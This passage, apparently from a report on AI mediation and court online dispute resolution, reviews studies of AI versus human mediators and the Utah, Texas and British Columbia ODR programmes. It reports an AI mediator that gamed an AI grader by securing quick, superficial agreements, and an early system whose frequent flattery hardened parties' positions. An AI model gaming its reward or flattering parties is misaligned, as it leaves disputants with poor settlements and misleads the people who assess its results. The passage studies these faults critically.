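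Then in June Bergen and Kraus published a comparison with professional mediators, though only for the preparation stage. Thirty-eight students prepared for the invented roommate quarrel in a conversation of eight to ten minutes, 20 with the AI system and 18 with a professional. Trust in the mediator rose by almost the same amount with the AI (from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale) as with the human (from 3.09 to 3.73). The AI was also better at working out what the students cared about, with a typical error 36% lower than the professionals'.

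The professional mediators were better at getting students to hold their positions less firmly. After talking to a human mediator, students rated the issues in dispute as less important than before, by 0.36 of a point on average. After talking to the AI, they rated them as slightly more important, by 0.20. This was the first version of the system, and 37% of its messages contained some affirmation, against 19% of the human mediators' messages. Bergen and Kraus suspect that this flattery was to blame. People who are told their position is reasonable have less reason to change it. Transformative mediators worry about this kind of effect, which a settlement rate or a satisfaction score could easily fail to show.

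But the human mediators did not produce recognition either, since neither group became significantly more ready to understand the roommates' side. The study had few students, an invented quarrel and only ten minutes for talking, so it is weak evidence about what a skilled mediator can achieve in an afternoon. But it suggests that short, cheap human mediation may not deliver the benefits that the objection attributes to mediation at its best.

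Software may also fall short on trust. *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) compared a human mediator with a pre-LLM automated one that helped people in a conflict create a story together. Participants rated the two as equivalent in effectiveness, efficiency and fairness but trusted the human more. Most people in the automated group thought their mediator was a person, so prejudice against machines can't explain the gap, and something in how the software behaved must have made it seem less trustworthy.

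It is harder to judge whether human mediators have the advantage on culture. McLaughlin cites research in which GPT models defaulted to Western, English-speaking values, and prompting them about a user's culture reduced the bias without removing it. A mediator who shares a party's background can understand them much better, but the shared background can also cause problems. In a school conflict, Caleb once brought in Jose, a junior mediator with a similar background to the Central American students. They chatted with him in Spanish slang, he got caught up in the emotion and started telling them off, and the Armenian students on the other side withdrew.

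### When the words are the same

Experiments on empathy come closest to showing whether people would mind an AI mediator that wrote exactly what a good human would have written. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes one in which everyone received AI-written replies with randomly assigned author labels. People rated the replies as more empathetic when the label named a human author. They also gave supposedly human replies lower ratings if they suspected that AI had edited them. A message that a mediator polishes with AI may therefore lose some of its effect if the parties guess that AI was used.

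People respond less well to a reply labelled as AI-written, but good wording can make up for this. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which AI replies did better than human ones until people learned the source. With honest labels, people felt equally heard by both. An AI mediator that discloses what it is might therefore do about as well as an ordinary human correspondent. However, the human repliers were not mediators, and none of the participants were trying to settle a dispute with somebody else.

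The subject of the dispute also seems to matter. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* reports two studies in which Japanese participants strongly preferred human adjudicators for disputes about personal relationships but were more open to AI in disputes with institutions or about procedures. The studies concern adjudication rather than mediation, but they suggest that parents arguing over their children would object to an AI mediator more than buyers seeking a refund from a shop would.

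AI judges raise a similar issue. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people regarded a proceeding before an AI judge as less fair than one before a human judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision people could interpret. This fits Lind and Tyler's findings on the benefit of having a say, and it means that at least part of that benefit survives when no human is listening.

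The most direct test in mediation comes from South Korea, where Hai Jin Park, a law professor and former judge, ran a web experiment with 1,000 participants on court-annexed mediation, which takes place within a court case. Park studied AI in two roles, as a chatbot that ran the mediation and as the drafter of the settlement plan. Participants were sceptical of AI mediation at first, but notably less so after they had gone through the process and seen the proposed settlement. They judged the AI's plans fairer and more accurate than human ones.

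Park's two accounts of the consequences differ slightly. In the conference abstract *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*, Park (2025) reported that neither AI role significantly changed people's willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the process. According to a lecture summary from a few months later (Park, 2026), perceptions of fairness and accuracy fully accounted for acceptance and satisfaction. Both can be true, because an AI plan might win some acceptance by seeming fairer while the overall difference is too small to detect. Neither summary gives the size of any effect, so the safest reading is that AI did not put people off once they had tried it. It would be too strong to say that AI made them more likely to settle.

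Park's participants tried the process because it was part of the experiment, but a sceptical defendant in a real small claim can choose not to log in, and so never have the experience that might change their mind. A court could compel people to attend, as England does, but compulsion raises problems of consent.

The experiment also suggests that requiring a mediator to give reasons can help or hinder settlement. A general explanation of the rules behind a proposal raised acceptance when a chatbot ran the mediation, but a case-specific explanation backfired when a human had written the proposal. Perhaps people who read exactly how a mediator weighed their claim find something to dispute, which would lower the settlement rate but help tenants who have a defence.

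Better evidence would come from real parties. *AI and Human Guidance in Labor Conciliation* is a registered field trial in which workers who face compulsory conciliation with an employer receive information from either trained law students or an interactive AI tool. It measures settlement amounts and trust in the justice system. The trial covers guidance before the session, so it can't show what happens when AI runs the session.

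Someone could accept all of these findings and still want a human mediator. A father who explains what a separation has done to his children may want another person to know it, and no survey can show that he is wrong to want that. A program can't give it to him, even if its replies make him feel better. A service should respect this wish where it can, particularly in family cases. But the wish is a much weaker reason to withhold an AI mediator from a tenant whose realistic alternative is a default judgment.

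### AI that prepares and a human who decides

Most practitioners think AI should prepare, summarise and suggest, and a human should decide. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* reports that the mediator Robert Bergman and his team concluded, while designing mediation software, that chatbots could be effective assistants but should not make decisions. The Singapore International Mediation Centre also limits AI to assisting. According to McLaughlin, its MAIA tool builds chronologies from the parties' documents, tabulates where the parties agree and differ, and drafts settlement agreements for lawyers to revise, but takes no part in the sessions.

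The public seems to like dividing the work between AI and a human mediator. Choi interviewed 12 potential clients and surveyed 152 people for *Using AI in My Disputes*, and they accepted a mediator's use of AI more readily for preparation than during a session. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, one recurring type of answer was that AI mediation is good, but only with a human involved.

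Many mediators want help from AI, although the profession is usually pictured as threatened by it. Of Garcia Ayala and colleagues' 21 interviewees, 16 were interested in an AI co-mediator that supports a session without taking it over. Ten wanted live notes and suggested questions, and eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one interviewee, Ivy, said can take her seven hours. Another, Juan, spends much of his time trying to reach people and would automate the voicemails and consent forms.

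Some mediators want AI to do what their role forbids. Sophie, a divorce mediator, sees clients who overestimate their chances outside mediation, and she feels unable to tell them. She thinks AI could give them a probability. That would be useful, but it would make her mediation evaluative while letting her feel that it was still facilitative. She also imagines a future in which mediators read transcripts and step in only when there's a problem. Lina, by contrast, thinks AI could replace judges, who weigh evidence, before mediators, who build trust.

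AI suggestions can help or hurt depending on how the mediator uses them. In one of Lina's cases, the software proposed a settlement figure that anchored the negotiation and stalled it. Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes a case that went better. A landlord wanted US$550,000 from a guarantor who refused to go above US$120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret and got both sides to agree to be bound by it if they reached an impasse. They went back to bargaining and settled at US$270,000. ChatGPT's figure was US$275,000, exactly half the landlord's demand, which doesn't suggest deep analysis. The secret figure worked as a threat, and an arbitrary one might have had the same effect.

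McLaughlin asks whether a mediator who presents an AI system's proposal without materially changing it is preparing or intervening. It makes no difference to the parties who ran the system, since the proposal reaches them with the mediator's authority behind it. A human is in charge only if they know the case well enough to have proposed something else.

Getting that knowledge takes work, and so does managing the tool. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an agent that alerts mediators when they stray from an agreed plan. In Jose's case, it would have flagged the Spanish slang from the start, when he was still building rapport with the students. They conclude that AI would rearrange mediators' hidden labour and add new work, such as checking the agent's output, defending it to the parties and sometimes overruling it.

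### The platform that added a human

Dyspute.ai offers an AI mediator called Adri for withheld deposits, missing refunds and similar disputes that usually don't reach a mediator. According to Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, published by the American Arbitration Association, Adri interviews each party privately, then immediately makes a non-binding proposal to avoid manoeuvring over who goes first. The parties vote on it, and each can see the other's vote but not their private comments. They can then make counteroffers or vote on revised proposals. Adri does no legal analysis, so it would not have told the tenant about her rent reduction.

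The trial version of the platform, launched in March 2025, had no human mediator. Many test users liked it but said, in founder Renee Jackson's words, "I would feel more comfortable if there was a human somewhere". Her team rebuilt the platform and now sells it to mediators and mediation organisations, who decide case by case when to step in. They can see everything, including the private interviews, and receive alerts about new votes or a party who has been silent for three days. Jackson suggests that a mediator with hundreds of cases can leave the smooth ones alone and step in where talks stall.

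This is good evidence that users want a person nearby, and providing one is a reasonable response, but it is weaker evidence that the person protects anyone. A mediator with 300 open cases and a 35-hour week has seven minutes a week for each. The alerts also direct that time towards parties who resist, and away from people like the tenant who accepted a bad payment plan with relief, or somebody who agreed out of fear.

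A human mediator with only a nominal role could even make things worse. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with customers of a large European savings bank. Customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a human banker had the final say over the AI's output than when the advice came from AI alone. This was because a person's involvement made the advice more appealing, not because customers expected it to be better. The advice was sound, so the customers gained. A mediator's name on a bad settlement would presumably also make a party more likely to accept it, and the party would be worse off.

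AI can also change how a human mediator treats a case. Huang, Liu and Tang (2024), in *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation*, registered a field experiment at a Chinese mediation centre in which some mediators see a prediction of how likely each dispute is to settle. The predictions could help mediators spend their time on the cases where it is most useful. They could equally lead mediators to give up early on people whose cases are rated unlikely to settle, and those cases would then fail as predicted.

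The other objection to human review is that it brings back the cost that excluded people in the first place. But at $90 an hour, a half-hour review costs $45, a tenth of the price of a five-hour mediation, so the tenant with a $600 deposit at stake would still come out well ahead. Half an hour is enough to read a short exchange of messages and call someone who seems to have given in too easily. Staff time still limits how many disputes a service can take.

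A service could cut the price further by having a person review only some cases. It could select those in which a party without a lawyer accepts the first offer, a party gives up most of a claim, or anyone mentions fear, along with a random sample of the rest. Reviewing 200 of every 1,000 disputes for half an hour each would cost $9,000, or $9 per dispute across all 1,000. But if the software were as poor at spotting fear as the weakest screening tools are at spotting violence, most disputes involving a frightened party would be among the 800 that nobody reviewed. That risk is probably acceptable for refunds and deposits, where the alternative is usually no help at all, but not for divorces, where a trained person should talk to each party alone before any software suggests terms.

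## Do the people shut out of court take part online?

A human reviewer can protect people only if their disputes reach the service, and mediation needs both sides. The access argument therefore depends on whether people who now ignore claims would respond to them online. Three court programmes, in Utah, Texas and British Columbia, have published enough figures to test this. None used an AI mediator, but defendants have to read the letter, find the website and log in whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

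Defendants very often ignore claims. In England and Wales, default judgments made up 94% of the 368,000 county court judgments in April to June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025) gives the same share of 331,000 judgments for July to September 2025. These figures leave out claims that the parties settled or dropped, so they are not comparable with the programme figures below, most of which are shares of all closed cases.

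### Utah: register within 14 days

The Utah Supreme Court set the rules for the state's pilot in *Standing Order No. 13* (2018) and predicted that it would "increase the participation rate of parties". The evaluators and the state drew up ten objectives and listed lower default rates first, according to the opening of the evaluation as reproduced by ADRIC, a Canadian dispute resolution institute.

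Under the order, a defendant has 14 days after receiving the summons to register on the website or ask for an exemption on grounds of undue hardship. If the defendant does neither, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment for up to the full amount claimed. A plaintiff who fails to register within seven days of filing loses the claim, but can normally file it again.

Utah's court assigns a human mediator, called a facilitator, only after both sides have registered. The facilitator can speak to each party alone, ask for evidence, assess the claim and any defences, and draft a settlement. Utah State Courts' *Small Claims ODR Volunteer Opportunity* advertises for volunteers to do this work.

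Samantha Thompson never took part online and did not know that the online system existed. She had taken out a payday loan, a small short-term loan at very high interest, and fell behind when her husband lost his job. The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* (2022) describes how an investigator came to her home with a summons that gave no date or place for a hearing. The instruction to register was in the middle of the third of five pages, and she missed it. Four weeks later she learned that she owed the lender US$671.42 plus US$324 in costs, and that the court had ordered deductions from her wages.

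The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, compared case records from before and after the change. At West Valley City, the first court in the pilot, the default rate rose from about 43% of cases to 59%. Almost all of the increase came from cases brought by companies, where the default rate rose from 46% to 62%. In cases brought by individuals, it stayed at about 20%. Five payday lenders filed 83% of all the cases.

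The result was different at Orem, the only other court with enough data to analyse. Its default rate fell from 51% to 46% after it joined the pilot in August 2019. The default rate in cases brought by its most frequent plaintiff, another payday lender, fell from 72% to 62%.

### How far the Utah figures can be trusted

Neither comparison has a control group, so other changes, most obviously the pandemic, may explain part of the results. The pandemic alone is a poor explanation for the rise in defaults at West Valley City, though. It overlapped with more than a third of the online period there, but with more than half of the online period at Orem, where defaults fell.

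A change in who was suing also explains little of the increase. Judging from the rounded default rates, companies' share of West Valley City cases rose from about 88% to 93%. At the old default rates, that shift would have raised the overall default rate by about one percentage point, but the actual increase was 16 points.

The individual plaintiffs are a rough comparison group, because their cases went through the same court and the same website. There were a few hundred of them at most, but a 16-point rise would be hard to miss even in a group that size. Something specific to company cases probably pushed defaults up. The Markup found dozens of cases in which payday lenders asked for a default judgment as soon as the 14 days ran out. A company with hundreds of cases can easily track that deadline, while a person suing a former roommate may not know about it. The roommate is also perhaps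 more likely to open the letter.

Misti Brunelle, who owns the company that sued Thompson, told The Markup that the system favours defendants because they no longer have to miss work or find a babysitter. She believed it had produced more settlements, some with payments as low as US$10 a month. Her company's default rate nevertheless rose from 49% to 65%, so most of the people it sued still never spoke to her. Settlements and defaults could both have risen if fewer cases ended in a trial or a dismissal.

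Justice Constandinos Himonas, who led the project, was just as positive. Law360's *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?* quotes him calling it a "pajama court" that people could use at two in the morning. In June 2020 he co-wrote a law review article that mentioned critics' fear that the system would become a pipeline for payday lenders, but found no sign in the data that it gave lenders an advantage. The Markup's figures for West Valley City, which run to January 2021, suggest otherwise. Brendan McCullagh, the judge who oversees that court, told The Markup that the courts had wanted to reduce defaults but had not yet done so.

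Defaults stayed very high at West Valley City under ODR, with 59% of cases ending in a default judgment. It is less certain that ODR raised them. The Resolution Systems Institute, a nonprofit that studies court mediation, reports that 36% of defendants in the pilot registered, and that half of those cases ended in a settlement or with the plaintiff dropping the claim. So the programme resolved about 18 of every 100 cases in the way it was designed to.

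In its December 2020 evaluation, the National Center for State Courts found fewer in-person hearings among cases not resolved online, an average time to closure five weeks shorter for most cases, and frequent use outside court hours. Its summary of the findings omits default rates, although reducing them was the first objective. The shorter time to closure is also weak evidence of access, because a default after 14 days closes a case faster than a hearing does.

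### The summons

A defendant who found the instruction on page three had to type in a case-sensitive, 55-character web address. The next page gave a different, 31-character address, supposedly for the same system.

In *The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform*, Butler, Mauet and colleagues (2020) tested the whole process for the Utah courts and the Pew Charitable Trusts, from reading the summons to signing a settlement. They worked in Arizona with people whose backgrounds matched those of Americans who borrow from non-bank lenders. Sixteen people took part in two rounds of tests, one with the existing website and one with a redesigned prototype. Others joined workshops on the redesign.

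People in the first round struggled with several stages of the process. They took nearly two minutes to type the address, and more than a third tried more than three times, according to The Markup's *Chatroom Justice* (2022). With so few participants, that was only a handful of people. Small tests like this are good for finding a step that doesn't work, but they can't measure how many real defendants gave up there. The tests probably understate the problem, since participants knew that researchers were watching and had agreed to finish the task.

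The Arizona team recommended a short address, a QR code and a more prominent explanation, ideally at the start of the summons. The independent evaluators also advised Utah to use the team's findings before expanding statewide, according to the State Justice Institute's *Utah Pilots ODR in Select Courts for Small Claims Caseload*. The courts took a year and a half to issue a new summons. The February 2022 version had a short address, a QR code and a phone number, but still did not mention the online system until the third page.

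No one seems to have published data on whether the new summons reduced defaults. A randomized experiment could have tested this cheaply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 59% to 54%, the courts would have needed to randomly assign about 1,540 defendants to get the old summons and the same number to get the new one. West Valley City alone had enough cases to do this in about two years, and several courts together could have done it much faster.

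### Collin County: 81 cases out of 2,148

Collin County, Texas, ran a one-year pilot at a court in Plano from September 2019, for debts and small claims of up to US$10,000. Parties could exchange text messages for 45 days, and either side could ask for a human mediator at a cost of US$40 each. The court told parties they had to take part, but failing to do so did not lead to a default judgment. It set a trial date as usual, so someone who never logged in could still be heard at trial.

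Shestowsky and Shack (2022), in *Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases*, counted how many cases got through each step.

| Step | Cases | Share of cases filed | Lost since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff filed a case | 2,148 | 100% | |
| Defendant filed an answer | 698 | 32% | 1,450 |
| Clerk marked the case for ODR | 422 | 20% | 276 |
| Case reached the platform | 341 | 16% | 81 |
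| At least one side used it | 170 | 8% | 171 |
| Both sides used it | 81 | 4% | 89 |

About 70% of the losses came before the defendant had answered. The platform could not have prevented these, because the court told people about it only after they had filed an answer. The judge had hoped that more people would take part if they could avoid a trip to the courthouse, but the defendants he most wanted to reach never heard of this option.

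Most of the 276 cases lost at the next step probably failed because an email address was missing. The court needed one for each side until the spring of 2020, when the software began to let people register with a case number. Another 81 cases contained data errors that stopped them from uploading, and many of these errors were never corrected. Thirty cases were ineligible because the platform allowed only one person on each side, which would exclude a couple who share a debt.

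Creditors were often absent too, with their lawyers using the platform in only 34% of debt cases. Large law firms file court papers from a central email address, and the platform's messages and reminders went there instead of to the lawyer on the case. Both sides took part in 19% of debt cases and exactly one side did in 26%, so defendants must have used the platform in about 30%. In more than a third of the cases where the defendant logged in, the creditor's side did not take part.

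Small claims did better, with both sides taking part in 48% of the cases on the platform. This matches the pattern at West Valley City, where the system worked worst in the cases that companies filed in bulk.

The people who did use the platform seem to have found it convenient, as 72% of recorded activity took place outside court hours. Both sides used it in 81 cases, and in 70% of those the defendant had no lawyer. A human mediator helped in 37 of them, and the parties resolved 73% of the 81 before trial, about the same share as in cases that did not use ODR. Shestowsky and Shack conclude that wider use of the platform would probably settle cases about as well as in-person mediation. That seems plausible, but both parties in these cases were willing to take part, and people who had to be pushed into it might settle less often.

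Collin County also shows that a before-and-after comparison can easily mislead. In the year before the pilot, defendants answered 29% of cases and defaults made up 24% of outcomes. During the pilot, defendants answered 32% and defaults fell to 18%. ODR can't have caused these changes, because defendants learned about the platform only after answering. The pandemic closed the courthouse from March to June 2020, and sheriff's deputies delivered few small claims summonses in that period.

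None of the users answered the survey, so what they thought of the system is unknown. Of the ten litigants who did respond, only one remembered receiving any information about it.

### British Columbia: a long fall and a recent rise

The Civil Resolution Tribunal has the most encouraging record. Defaults and non-compliance decisions, which include cases where a party stopped following the tribunal's directions, fell from 39% of closed small claims in 2018/19 to 22% in 2024/25. The tribunal presents this as progress in getting respondents to take part, but its more recent monthly reports are less encouraging.

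| Period | Default and non-compliance decisions | Small claims closed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | | | 39% |
| 2022/23 | 837 | 3,611 | 23% |
| 2023/24 | 1,101 | 4,457 | 25% |
| 2024/25 | 1,044 | 4,715 | 22% |
| October 2025, during a strike | 13 | 193 | 7% |
| Three months in spring and summer 2026 | 520 | 1,549 | 34% |

The Civil Resolution Tribunal reported 190 such decisions among 548 closures (35%) in the latest of those three months, 182 among 503 the month before, and 148 among 498 in one spring month.

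A single month is not reliable evidence of a trend. In one month around mid-2024, the share reached 28% in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's statistics, but the figure for the whole year was 22%. The share also depends on which cases staff close. A default takes less work than a disputed claim, so a tribunal with a backlog may close more of the uncontested cases first, which would raise the share even if respondents behaved as before.

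Catching up after the strike could also explain some of the increase, but only a small part. Staff walked out from late September to late October 2025, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025) shows only 13 default and non-compliance decisions for October, about 75 fewer than the monthly average of 87 in 2024/25. The three months in 2026 had about 260 more decisions than they would have had at that average rate.

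New claims per month also rose by about 30%, but this again explains only part of the increase. Default and non-compliance decisions went from 18 for every 100 new small claims in 2024/25 to 28 in the three months of 2026. The tribunal could show what happened by grouping defaults by when each claim was filed. Until it does, 22% can't be treated as the current rate, and it is too early to say that the improvement since 2018/19 has disappeared.

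Part of the earlier fall in the default share of closures may also have come from more applicants withdrawing their claims, which lowers that share even when no more respondents reply. Withdrawals made up 42% of small claims closures in the three months of 2026, while recorded agreements made up only 5%. Some withdrawals follow a private deal, but others may come from applicants who got tired of waiting, since the tribunal has long delays.

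### What separates the programmes

The three programmes handled different claims in different places, so comparing them can suggest which features matter but can't prove it. The most obvious candidate is Utah's penalty, under which failing to register online could lead directly to a default judgment. The Markup examined several other American programmes and found none with such a penalty. In those programmes, the service was voluntary or the court scheduled an ordinary hearing.

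But British Columbia also allows default judgments and gives respondents the same 14 days. The important difference is what a person has to do to avoid one. In Utah the defendant had to register on a website or persuade the court to grant an exemption. In British Columbia a respondent can reply online, by post, by phone or at one of 65 government service offices. The tribunal offers free telephone interpretation and lets people bring a helper. Default judgments are much easier to defend when people have several ways to answer a claim.

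Notice matters at least as much. Utah put the instruction on page three, and Collin County sent it to people who had already responded. The Civil Resolution Tribunal normally sends the notice itself, and it tests new tools with community advocates before using them. It still cancelled 73 default or non-compliance decisions in 2024/25, equal to about 7% of the number it issued that year, generally because the respondent had never received the notice. The count includes only people who found out in time and asked for a cancellation.

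The National Consumer Law Center, an American consumer advocacy nonprofit, recommends in *Consumer Protection and Court-Sponsored Online Dispute Resolution in Collection Lawsuits* (2023) that courts make ODR optional in debt cases, so that defendants can try it without penalty and return to an ordinary court at any time. It also wants courts to offer a free phone option, screen for people who need an interpreter, and write notices that are easy to understand. It says creditors should have to upload basic documents about the debt before they can file a case.

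Other recommendations cover what happens after a defendant logs in. Neutral staff should monitor the chat and be able to end it if a collector is abusive. The software should show how much a payment plan would cost over time and check for income that creditors cannot legally take. Defendants should also be able to cancel a settlement during a waiting period.

Few people may use ODR if it is optional. Collin County enrolled cases automatically because its staff had heard that courts with opt-in systems struggled to attract users, but participation was still very low. An optional system also doesn't solve the older problem, because a defendant who skips the website must still answer the lawsuit or attend a hearing. The best combination is probably automatic enrolment with an ordinary hearing for anyone who doesn't log in. That protects people like Thompson from losing a case because they missed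 a web address, though it saves the court less work.

Courts have not settled on one approach. Of the 14 programmes the National Consumer Law Center listed in June 2023, eight were mandatory in at least some cases. Hawaii keeps businesses out of its small claims programme, which prevents payday lenders from dominating it but also gives the people businesses sue no online option. Utah had extended its system to 37 of its 115 local courts.

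The centre also lists what courts should measure, starting with default rates, the share of cases that end in the consumer's favour, the size of settlements compared with the original claim, and the number of wage deductions. Few of these figures exist for any of the three programmes, so it is hard to say whether the people who did log in were better off.

### Who is still missing

Online courts remove real barriers to attending court. ProPublica's *They Loan You Money. Then They Get a Warrant for Your Arrest* describes Utah borrowers who missed court hearings about their debts, including a 70-year-old veteran who could not afford petrol and two others who could not take time off work. A website would have helped all three if they had known about it. It would not have helped another man, who said that nobody had personally told him of his court date.

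Going online also adds barriers. A defendant needs a device, an internet connection, an email address and enough confidence to use them for a legal matter. In Collin County, a clerk occasionally sent a case to in-person mediation instead because one of the parties had poor English or could not use the platform. Utah's hardship exemption is less useful because defendants have to request it within the same 14 days, and someone who cannot read the summons is unlikely to find the exemption in it.

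Satisfaction surveys provide little information about these people. The Civil Resolution Tribunal reports that over 99% of participants chose its online services, but that figure excludes respondents who never replied. Only 4% of the people invited to its 2024/25 survey completed it. Of those who did, 71% had brought the claim and 20% were respondents. 94% spoke English at home, and 71% had at least a college or university degree. Their generally favourable answers are useful feedback from confident users, but cannot show whether a respondent with little English found the process manageable.

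Distrust is harder to measure than lack of a device. The National Consumer Law Center points out that court-run ODR has not had time to earn the public's trust. A letter about a debt with an unfamiliar web address can easily look like a scam, so a cautious person might reasonably ignore it. Courts could help by printing a phone number on the letter that a court employee answers and sending reminders from an official address.

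### What an AI mediator could change

An AI mediator that begins only after both parties log in would come too late to help most of these people. In Collin County, about 22 of the 81 cases that both sides took online did not resolve before trial. If an AI mediator had settled all of them, it would have changed the outcome of only 1% of the cases filed.

Utah had more room for improvement, since 36 of every 100 defendants registered and about 18 of those cases ended in a settlement or a dropped claim. An AI mediator that raised the success rate among registered cases from 50% to 75% would resolve nine more cases in every 100. A clearer summons that raised registration from 36 to 54, with the same 50% success rate, would also resolve nine more, and another nine defendants would get a hearing instead of a default judgment. The extra defendants might be harder to settle with, but changing the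 summons would cost much less.

Language models could do more good earlier in the process. Thompson might have photographed her summons and asked a model to explain it in plain words. A tool run by the court could have told her the deadline, registered her and asked whether she disputed the debt. It could do the same in Spanish. In 2020, Butler and colleagues listed Spanish resources among the questions for further study. They also suggested a chatbot to speed up the facilitators' conversations, but those start only after registration.

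Such a tool needs to be more accurate than a mediator that suggests terms, because a party can refuse a bad suggestion, but someone who is given the wrong deadline may lose the case without knowing why. The court should therefore calculate the date from its own records and use the language model only to explain it. The court should also accept a reply to the tool as an answer to the claim, so that a defendant who has explained their side doesn't lose for failing to open an account.

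Tools of this kind cannot help a defendant who never receives the summons or make an absent creditor negotiate. Courts can address both problems by requiring better proof of delivery before granting a default judgment and by dismissing the claims of creditors who ignore the platform. Utah's order already lets defendants ask for a dismissal if the plaintiff doesn't respond to the facilitator within ten days, but defendants must register before they can use this rule.

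## Do AI mediators help people reach good settlements?

Nobody has shown that an AI mediator could raise the success rate in a programme like Utah's from 50% to 75%. Most experiments so far look at outcomes that are easier to measure, such as what strangers think of a mediator's messages or how satisfied the parties feel a few minutes after the deal.

A good settlement should also come reasonably close to what a tribunal would have ordered, and still hold when the payments fall due.

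### Comparing messages on paper

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o with people on 50 invented disputes, each only four messages long, about matters such as barking dogs and a laptop warranty. For each dispute, a person and the model each chose up to three of the 13 kinds of intervention listed in a Canadian government guide, such as encouraging the parties to exchange information or suggesting a break. Each then wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators compared the two responses without knowing which was the model's.

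The evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention as good as the person's or better in 62% of disputes, but that figure includes ties. The model's choice was better in 22 disputes, worse in 19 and equal in 9, so the two were about level. The model did much better at writing messages. The evaluators preferred its messages in 60% of disputes and the person's in only 16%, even though the model had to base its messages on the kinds of intervention the person had chosen.

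The human-written messages came from members of the research team who had no training in mediation and were not native English speakers, so the result shows little about professionals. The evaluators had no mediation training either, and they tended to mark people down for proposing a specific solution or saying who was at fault. In one dispute, B refused to delete a picture of A from social media and made fun of A. The person mediating wrote that B must delete it because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that both of them found funny. The evaluator preferred the model's message, which was more polite but left out the legal point, which A needed to know if the person was right.

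Tan and colleagues found no invented facts or harmful remarks in the model's 50 messages. With a sample that small, the true fault rate could still be nearly 6%, which would be far too high for a service that handles thousands of disputes.

*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) used more realistic material, recordings of 1,782 pairs of people acting out the dispute over the basketball jersey. GPT-4 read each conversation step by step and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 in disputes that settled. The model clearly recognised trouble, though the averages include the last exchanges, when the failure may have been obvious to anybody.

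Novices recruited online then acted as mediators for some of the same recordings, choosing where to step in and what to say. Another 106 people each compared one of these interventions with one by the model, and 71 preferred the model's. The comparisons covered only 20 disputes, all ones in which both the model and the novice had chosen to speak. The judges also had to guess what would help, since the recorded parties could not respond.

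### How much the novices helped

Hale and colleagues then staged 98 live disputes, each with a buyer, a seller and a novice human mediator. The novices made little difference. The parties settled 81% of disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The mediators rated their own help more highly than the buyers and sellers did.

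Hale and colleagues studied disputes mediated by novices without AI, then worked out when GPT-4o would have stepped in. In the half of disputes where the novice's timing was closest to the model's, 11% ended in an impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The team takes this as a sign that mediating like an LLM works.

The link between matching the model and settling may instead reflect how calm the dispute was. In a calm dispute, the model and the novice both rarely intervene, so their timing matches, and the dispute settles anyway. In a bitter dispute, the model would have intervened repeatedly, so its timing would differ greatly from that of a novice who spoke once. The team also compared the reasons for intervening, leaving out disputes in which the novice never spoke, and again found fewer impasses where novice and model agreed. Calmness explains this second result less well, but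 the result is still a correlation.

### Simulated parties

Real mediation is confidential, so some researchers have replaced the parties with language models. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, 2025) took 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court and ran more than 14,000 mediations in which language models played every participant. Legal experts compared 20 of these with versions that other experts had written for the same cases, and on most points they had no preference. This shows that the simulations look plausible to lawyers, but the experts did not compare them with records of real sessions.

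The mediator succeeded in 82% of cases when the parties had no particular instructions. When the researchers told every party to compete, success fell to 11%, and when they told every party to collaborate, it rose to 99%. The parties were models following instructions, so these figures are not evidence about people. They do show how a settlement rate can mislead, because the mediator was the same throughout and only the parties changed. A platform that advertises a 90% settlement rate may simply attract cooperative people, and nobody can tell without a comparison group.

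In the same simulations, parties told to put the other side first accepted 97% of settlements, but their average satisfaction was slightly lower than in the ordinary runs. However, a language model's satisfaction scores for these mediations agreed poorly with the experts' scores, and the experts agreed just as poorly with each other.

In the project's most useful test, which doesn't depend on simulated people, Chen and colleagues compared the laws the mediator cited with a list that human experts drew up for each case. The best model found 30% of the listed laws, or 36% with a search tool that returned ten laws. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would presumably do better. A mediator that misses two-thirds of the relevant law could still produce a high settlement rate, because parties who also don't know the law have no reason to object.

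Wei and colleagues trained an AI mediator on published Chinese cases and found that their simulated parties settled 68% of disputes even when the mediator chose its strategies at random. Real people are much harder to satisfy. The trained mediator settled 91%, but it also showed a fault they call short-cut resolution, in which a mediator gets a quick, superficial agreement that leaves some of the parties' claims unaddressed. Another AI model graded the results, and the mediator learned to end the conversation as soon as the agreement would get a passing grade.

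Wei and colleagues tracked how far each party's attitude moved during the mediation. On that measure, their system scored 9% below the best of the untrained models, although it settled more cases. A company that trains its mediator on settlement rates rewards it for closing disputes, and would probably get some agreements that settle the rent when nobody has raised a problem with the heating. The models in the study were small or old, but a better model trained this way would have the same incentive.

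### An AI mediator in a live dispute

The closest test so far is an experiment Hale and Gratch published in September 2026. They recruited 164 people to play the seller in the jersey dispute, with either an AI mediator, a novice human mediator recruited online, or no mediator. The buyer was always an AI, GPT-4o.

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Novice human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
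| Ended in an impasse | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | | 6.2 |
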